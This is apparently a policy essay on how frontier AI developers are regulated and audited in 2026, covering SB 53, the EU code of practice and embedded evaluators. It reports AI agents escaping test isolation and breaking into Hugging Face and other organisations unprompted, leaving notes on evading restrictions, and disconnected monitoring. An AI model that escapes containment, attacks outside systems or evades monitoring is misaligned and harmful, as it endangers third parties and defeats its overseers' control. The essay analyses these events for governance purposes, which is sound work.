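The new framework's highest level for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, but the framework contains no promise to halt development and lacks the disputed clause on internal use. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they evade human oversight. It replaces the specific rules with a general promise not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

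A dispute like the one in February would therefore be harder to bring under SB 53 today. A lawyer could still argue that the two frameworks belong together, since OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices. OpenAI (2026) also called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new framework. But the separation makes it easier to argue that the older promises go beyond what the law can enforce.

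OpenAI promises to publish and justify material changes to the new framework, as SB 53 requires. But if it loosened its promise to halt development, it could argue that it didn't have to publish or justify the change, because that promise is in the other document.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. They ran as agents, meaning they could take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

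OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards it applies to public models. This is normal for such a test, and OpenAI calls for it in the Preparedness Framework, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to attack anything. But removing safeguards leaves the isolation of the test environment as one of the few remaining protections.

The isolation failed, and the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. A letter from 15 state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 hostile actions and a report that the agents had used logins for four other services. California says that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days.

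Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it, days later. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident".

The letter also cites press reports of earlier warnings. One agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get round OpenAI's restrictions. In other tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. Employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI had reason to doubt its controls before July, though the reports do not establish what its leaders knew.

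This was an unusual way to discover a possible breach of a rule that governs what happens inside a company. The victim had its own records and knew how to read them. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, the public might have depended on OpenAI to disclose the damage.

### Had OpenAI passed its own limit?

Four days after the disclosure, several AI safety experts argued that the models had probably reached the Critical threshold, in which case OpenAI should have halted their development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Calvin as saying "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria". Johnston thought a plain reading supported this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

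The first of two ways to meet the cybersecurity threshold requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. The reports do not establish this ability. Johnston acknowledged that a model might first have to exploit more serious kinds of flaw, such as one that gives deep control of a computer's operating system.

The second way fits better. It requires a model to devise and carry out a new strategy against a well-defended target when it has only a general goal. The agents had been given a test, and they attacked Hugging Face without being told to. It is still debatable whether the strategy was new enough and the company well enough defended, and OpenAI has not published definitions that would settle this.

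OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, but said it was doing a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. An eWeek headline in August described OpenAI's models as reaching the Critical threshold, but that is weak evidence of what the Safety Advisory Group formally decided. Without knowing the group's decision, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI broke its promise to halt development, kept it, or concluded that the promise did not apply.

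The attack also weakened OpenAI's position on the clause from February. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the agents had apparently worked for days without human direction. Those facts seem to satisfy even OpenAI's narrower reading of the clause. Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI might reply that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase the framework does not define. The attack does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous, because more capable models carried it out five months later.

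### From a letter to a lawsuit

On 3 August the 15 attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the company might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

They also asked it to stop all tests that prompted its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely. The request is understandable, but OpenAI uses such tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. If it stopped testing for a long time but kept developing models, it would know less about more powerful models.

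The letter imposed no new legal obligations on OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), who had signed it, went further on 24 August by announcing a subpoena, a legal demand for information.

California was not among the 15 states but started its own investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a subpoena at the end of September, about a month after making the investigation public (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

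In late September a nonprofit also sued OpenAI over the attack, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. On 12 November four private groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies, seeking a court order about the companies' conduct.

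Bonta sued OpenAI four days later in San Francisco Superior Court. According to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wrote in his newsletter that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety". Reports up to 23 November mention no ruling and no formal answer from OpenAI in court.

### What California alleges

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger or interfere with the public at large. Both laws predate SB 53, which neither the title page nor the opening paragraphs mention. The state could still rely on SB 53, because a breach of another statute can count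 as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law.

Bonta's deception claim is that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances about its tests, promising robust monitoring, secure test environments and safeguards throughout development. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He does not identify those policies or quote the Preparedness Framework in the opening paragraphs, so his central claims do not seem to depend on whether the models were High or Critical.

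His nuisance claim is that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. He cites other attacks since July, including one on a foreign government database containing sensitive health information and another in which agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems.

The table separates what OpenAI has reportedly acknowledged or said in its defence from what the state still has to prove.

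| Subject | OpenAI's position | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. | The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and the environment was flawed. |
| Discovery | OpenAI found out when Hugging Face told it. | OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of an escape in the preceding weeks. |
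| Other incidents | According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times. | OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about, and there may be more. |
| The investigation | OpenAI says that it has worked constructively with the attorney general. | OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. |

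*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking civil penalties and an order to end the alleged nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the accusation that OpenAI stonewalled the state's investigations.

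OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions.

The first part of this answer has some force, because other developers' models, including Anthropic's, have also broken into outside systems during tests. If the whole industry had the same difficulty, a court may be less willing to find that OpenAI was unusually careless. But this does little to rebut the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI said and whether it was true. The later improvements may affect what a judge orders, but they don't change whether an earlier statement was accurate.

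### What it means to rely on older law

If California relies mainly on its older laws, the case depends much less on what OpenAI chose to put in its framework. Under SB 53, the state would have had to find a breach of the Frontier Governance Framework or of another specific duty in the act. The framework's closest promise may be that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outside access. OpenAI could answer that it had such a system and that the agents found an unknown flaw in it.

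SB 53 bans false statements only about certain subjects, such as catastrophic risk, so it might not cover an assurance that a test environment was secure. The unfair competition law is broader and could cover misleading statements about much smaller dangers.

SB 53's fines are tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. An order to change how it tests models, perhaps under a court's supervision, could affect its work much more, and losing the related profits might cost it more than the fines.

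Like the law of armed conflict, these older laws apply regardless of a developer's internal rules. A developer could follow its own framework exactly and still break the law by deceiving the public or creating a nuisance. This is a useful limit on companies that write themselves easy rules.

But general laws give engineers little guidance in advance. The law on public nuisance does not specify how securely a company must isolate a model or how soon it must notice an escape. A judge will have to work out what these laws require of AI tests, perhaps years after the attack. The judge may also decide that a danger to computers across the internet is too broad or uncertain to count as a nuisance. Or OpenAI might settle, which could bind it to new rules without producing a ruling to guide other companies.

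The deception claim could lead lawyers to advise companies to make fewer specific promises, as SB 53 might. If OpenAI had never said it monitored its tests closely, the state would have a weaker case that it misled anyone. The nuisance claim does not have this drawback because it concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created, not how the company described it.

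## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. As in California, each developer writes its own framework, but the EU's code prescribes much more of the content. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

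### From the act to the code

Article 55 of the act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

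The article is brief, and the code fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) write in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its legal duties.

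The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the office's powers began on schedule. The EU has postponed other parts of the act, but not the rules for general-purpose models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 for the rules on high-risk AI systems. Developers still have until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before August 2025 into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

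### What the company writes and who reads it

A signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful people. For each risk, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now.

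The company must also give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it releases the model. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless they have not changed or a better one is about to replace them. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version without delay.

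The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. The public may see much less of it, because companies publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The code also covers who manages risk inside the company. One way to comply is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who is not also responsible for research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the legal meaning of this part of the code and provides a checklist. OpenAI decided for itself what an ambiguous clause in its Preparedness Framework meant, whereas signatories of the code have an interpretation from the regulator's side, though such a report probably does not bind a court.

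### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 of the chapter requires a company to set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them before it proceeds. The table shows what the code specifies and what it leaves the company to decide.

| Step | Fixed by the code | Chosen by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Each of the four risks needs measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including one the model has not reached. | The number of tiers, the tests and the scores |
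| Acceptable risk | The company must explain how its tiers keep the risk acceptable. | How much risk is acceptable |
| Safety margin | The margin must allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. | The size of the margin |
| Decision | The company may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. | Which safeguards to add, and whether to restrict, delay or withdraw the model |

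Suppose two companies test their models on the same 100 simulated cyberattacks, and both models succeed in 60. One company starts its next risk tier at 50 successes, so it must add safeguards. The other starts its next tier at 80, with a safety margin of ten, so it can release its model without adding any. Both companies could be following the code if they have good arguments for their thresholds.

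Even so, a company cannot write that it will judge each model case by case, though that might be enough in California. The commitment in the last row is similar to the promise that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February 2026. Anthropic has signed the code, so it has agreed not to continue developing a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The code makes no exception for a company whose rivals are going ahead, though Anthropic still judges which risks are acceptable.

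### External evaluation and its exceptions

Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate a model before release, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The company must know the earlier model well, and the new one must score no more than trivially higher on relevant tests and show no sign of a new danger. The earlier model must have been through the full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the code was published. A company could rarely use this exception for a model that advances the frontier.

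The second exception is for companies that search early but cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. How often companies can use this exception depends on who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on that question.

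After release, a company must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. This is a clear improvement on the company frameworks in the SaferAI study, which all scored zero on this point.

### Incidents and changes to the framework

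The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm.

| The model contributed to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of certain fundamental-rights laws | 15 days |

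The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Unlike California's law, the code covers thefts of model weights even when nobody is injured. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have to be reported within five days. But OpenAI says it learned of its agents' role only days after the attack, so the five days would have started only then. According to an earlier Euractiv headline, OpenAI notified the EU under the act. But according to the Chinese report, Brando Benifei, who had steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard of the attack from "a company blog post". Both accounts could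 be true if OpenAI published the post before it notified the EU.

Companies can change their frameworks without permission, but they must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The rules don't expressly stop a company from raising a tier that a new model has just reached, but the company would have to explain the change to a regulator that can object. At least once a year after releasing a model, a company must check whether it has followed its framework and record any breaches.

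### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that xAI supported the safety rules but thought that other parts of the act and code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

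Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the online encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

All of them still have to obey the act if they offer such models in the EU. Signing mostly gives a company a better idea of what the regulator expects. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

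### Powers and fines

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The US state laws have no equivalent.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. That is 1,500 times California's maximum per violation. It also far exceeds the cost of a week's delay in the California example, so breaking the rules to save a week would not be worth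 it if the company expected to be caught.

A fine will probably take time, because a company can see the Commission's file and reply to its preliminary findings. These rights are set out in a regulation in force since 10 August 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces. The regulation also covers how the Commission appoints independent experts and gets access to a model for its own evaluations.

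### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The office also asked these developers what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

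In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their agents broke into outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these documents insufficient. Reports up to 2 December mention no fine, recall or finding that a company broke the rules.

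Some lawyers doubt that the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption may not help OpenAI much with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has a better argument for the unreleased model that also took part. The code covers a model's whole life, including development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the act. If the lawyers are right, the code's promises about unreleased models will be hard to enforce, although those models may be the most dangerous ones. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has said the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents.

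### Too heavy or too loose

Like Meta and xAI, the US government criticised the code for asking too much. It also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Virkkunen told sceptical companies that industry had helped design the code.

AI companies were already taking some of the safety measures in the code. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the safety measures in the third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. But a relevant passage may state only a vague aim, so following the code could still add a lot of work.

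The burden also depends on how many companies must comply. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote for about 5 to 15 developers. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years and urge the Commission to update it. If the Commission doesn't, the objection will become much stronger, because rules meant for the largest developers would apply to far smaller ones.

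The opposite criticism, which also applies to the state laws, is that companies still decide how much risk the public should bear. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how signatories themselves assess whether a model's risks are acceptable before deploying it.

The reply is that the company's judgement is not final, because the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the act. The AI Office can therefore reject a weak justification even if the company has followed its own criteria exactly. I find this fairly convincing as a matter of law, and it is the main advantage over SB 53. In practice, the office needs staff who can argue with a developer about its own model. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before the powers took effect, while the drafters had wanted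 100 in the safety unit alone. The requests that Virkkunen has described cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but not how much risk a company accepts.

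## Outside examiners inside AI companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, with access to internal models and records, though no law required it. In a September essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Dario Amodei proposed this for every frontier developer and committed Anthropic to it whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access" and would, among other things, verify that the company kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI, but OpenAI has so far offered much less.

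### Why evaluators want to work inside

Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo thinks tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

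An examiner inside a company could try to determine whether a model is dangerous, whether a safeguard is adequate, or whether the company kept its own rule. Judging the danger requires experiments on the model. Judging a safeguard involves trying to defeat it or looking for cases it misses. Checking compliance mostly requires the text of the rule and the company's records, so a good accountant could often do it.

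Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies do not make structured safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. These problems are serious for anyone judging models or safeguards, but they matter much less for procedural rules. For example, an examiner could already check whether Anthropic published a risk analysis within 30 days.

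### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The six evaluators have company equipment and desks. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

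Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it. METR said in its *Updates* in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it probably does not need Anthropic's money. But AI companies, including Anthropic, have given it access to models and tokens (credits for running them), and it could not do this work without their cooperation.

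Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. That seems the stronger objection, because better rules on conflicts of interest would not fix it. Ending the arrangement after an unfavourable report would look bad for Anthropic, but that gives METR only some protection.

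Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want confidential details to help its competitors move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. Cotra's essay warns against relying on such opaque judgement, though METR's is probably better than Anthropic's alone.

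Five days later Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automating AI research, which METR thought the July models might already have crossed. The timing suggests that the outside assessment may have made it harder for Anthropic to avoid acknowledging this, though Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion without it.

### Reviews under section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. Section 3.6 requires one if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if readers of only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions were right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each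 classify a report this way. The trust can also ask for a review of any report, in public or in private.

Anthropic thinks its newest released model probably does not meet the threshold on its own, so it could argue that it has no "highly capable" model yet and does not have to arrange a review. That argument would be hard to defend, because elsewhere in the policy Anthropic lists external review among the things it will do once it reaches the threshold.

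Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. They need experience with dangerous capabilities and with how tests can mislead. Their organisation, the people doing the review and those people's superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors also may not be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone at the company. These rules address part of Gyges's complaint, but they do not cover ordinary friendships or shared offices.

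Anthropic may redact the reviewers' copy of the risk report only when it needs to for legal reasons, not just because a passage is sensitive. It can give different sections to different reviewers, as long as every section goes to at least one of them. The reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, note any disagreements, suggest ways to reduce the risks and judge whether the public redactions are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise write what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

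The main weakness is that a review can expose a bad decision but will usually come too late to prevent it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, so normally after Anthropic's executives have approved it. Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days, though it says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

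Even so, a review can be critical. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but not that the report had established this. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but it also had other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published a second review covering the expected changes.

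### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the organisations' own announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions of their work, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
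| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's own software |

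OpenAI has also tentatively agreed to have METR assess its monitoring, where outside testers have already found gaps.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Each Transluce staff member involved needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got, and it can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

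Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, since one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The Safety and Security Committee will get the complete report, so a serious finding would at least reach people who can review management's decisions.

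Apollo Research plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but Apollo could not publish an engineer's warning if OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo could not verify it from the records. Apollo could only say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

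NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved, so an employee who wanted to report a breach quietly would probably go elsewhere. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they could ask to speak to other employees.

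OpenAI can also request delays to publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for assessors. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI broke one of its own rules, because publishing that would not usually help an attacker.

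Apollo's pilot with OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks, so both can end without OpenAI expelling anyone. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, though he is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that OpenAI might buy is in an awkward position to inspect it.

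### Who checks the company's rules

The arrangements cover models and safeguards much better than they cover compliance.

| Arrangement | Is the model dangerous? | Is the safeguard adequate? | Did the company keep its rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Partly: METR has judged whether models crossed a threshold |
| Section 3.6 review | Yes | Yes | Only if a reviewer raises it |
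| Anthropic's yearly procedural review | No | No | Yes, for the main procedures |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes | Yes, for detecting subversion | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Yes | Yes, if the monitoring assessment goes ahead | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Indirectly | Partly: it assesses OpenAI's tests | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Yes | Partly: it helps OpenAI correct training | No |

None of the four published scopes for outside assessors at OpenAI includes checking whether the company followed its Preparedness Framework. The assessors could find alarming behaviour in a model without anyone outside OpenAI deciding whether the model counted as Critical under the framework or whether the company should have halted its development. OpenAI could fix this fairly easily by giving one assessor the Safety Advisory Group's records and asking whether the group's decisions matched the framework.

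### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic has likened the METR team to resident bank examiners. Embedded evaluators and bank examiners both work on site and can see far more than an outsider who reads published reports, but bank examiners also have legal authority.

In the United States, an examiner of a national bank may by law examine all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a federal crime. If examiners find unsafe practices or breaches of the law, their agency can impose fines, remove executives and order the bank to stop. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can also end a bank's deposit insurance. National banks pay fees towards their supervision, but they cannot choose their examiners or send them away.

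METR has none of these powers. If Anthropic refused to hand over a document, METR could complain in public but could not compel the company to produce it. It also cannot order Anthropic to delay a model, even one it finds very dangerous. OpenAI decides what Transluce may see and which Transluce staff may come.

METR has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner, whose reports are normally confidential. An examiner can keep a finding secret because the agency can act on it, but METR has to rely mostly on publicity, so redactions weaken its influence more.

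Legal powers do not guarantee good supervision. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse concluded that supervisors had found problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. METR would have had no power to make an AI company fix any problems it found.

At present METR can publish its opinion of Anthropic's safety arguments, but Anthropic itself decides whether they are adequate. Anthropic openly favours stronger outside control, and writes in its policy that the best approach would probably be for third parties to govern all frontier developers and make that decision for them. Gyges therefore goes too far in saying that the suggestion that METR could be a meaningful check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

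## A draft rule for cybersecurity tests, tried on Anthropic's 2026 incidents

In 2026 Claude models broke into the computers of several outside organisations while Anthropic and its partners were testing them. The people running the tests wrongly thought the models were sealed off from the internet, and nobody had decided to attack anyone. A short rule for those people, drafted like a military rule of engagement, might have prevented most of the harm.

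### What went wrong in the tests

Four of the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, built the exercises. The models ran without their usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access, because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. That post, from 30 July, covers three of these incidents. In September Anthropic disclosed the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and published a longer assessment of the other three.

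| Model | Harm | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside organisations | Began the break-ins after it was unable to abort its task |
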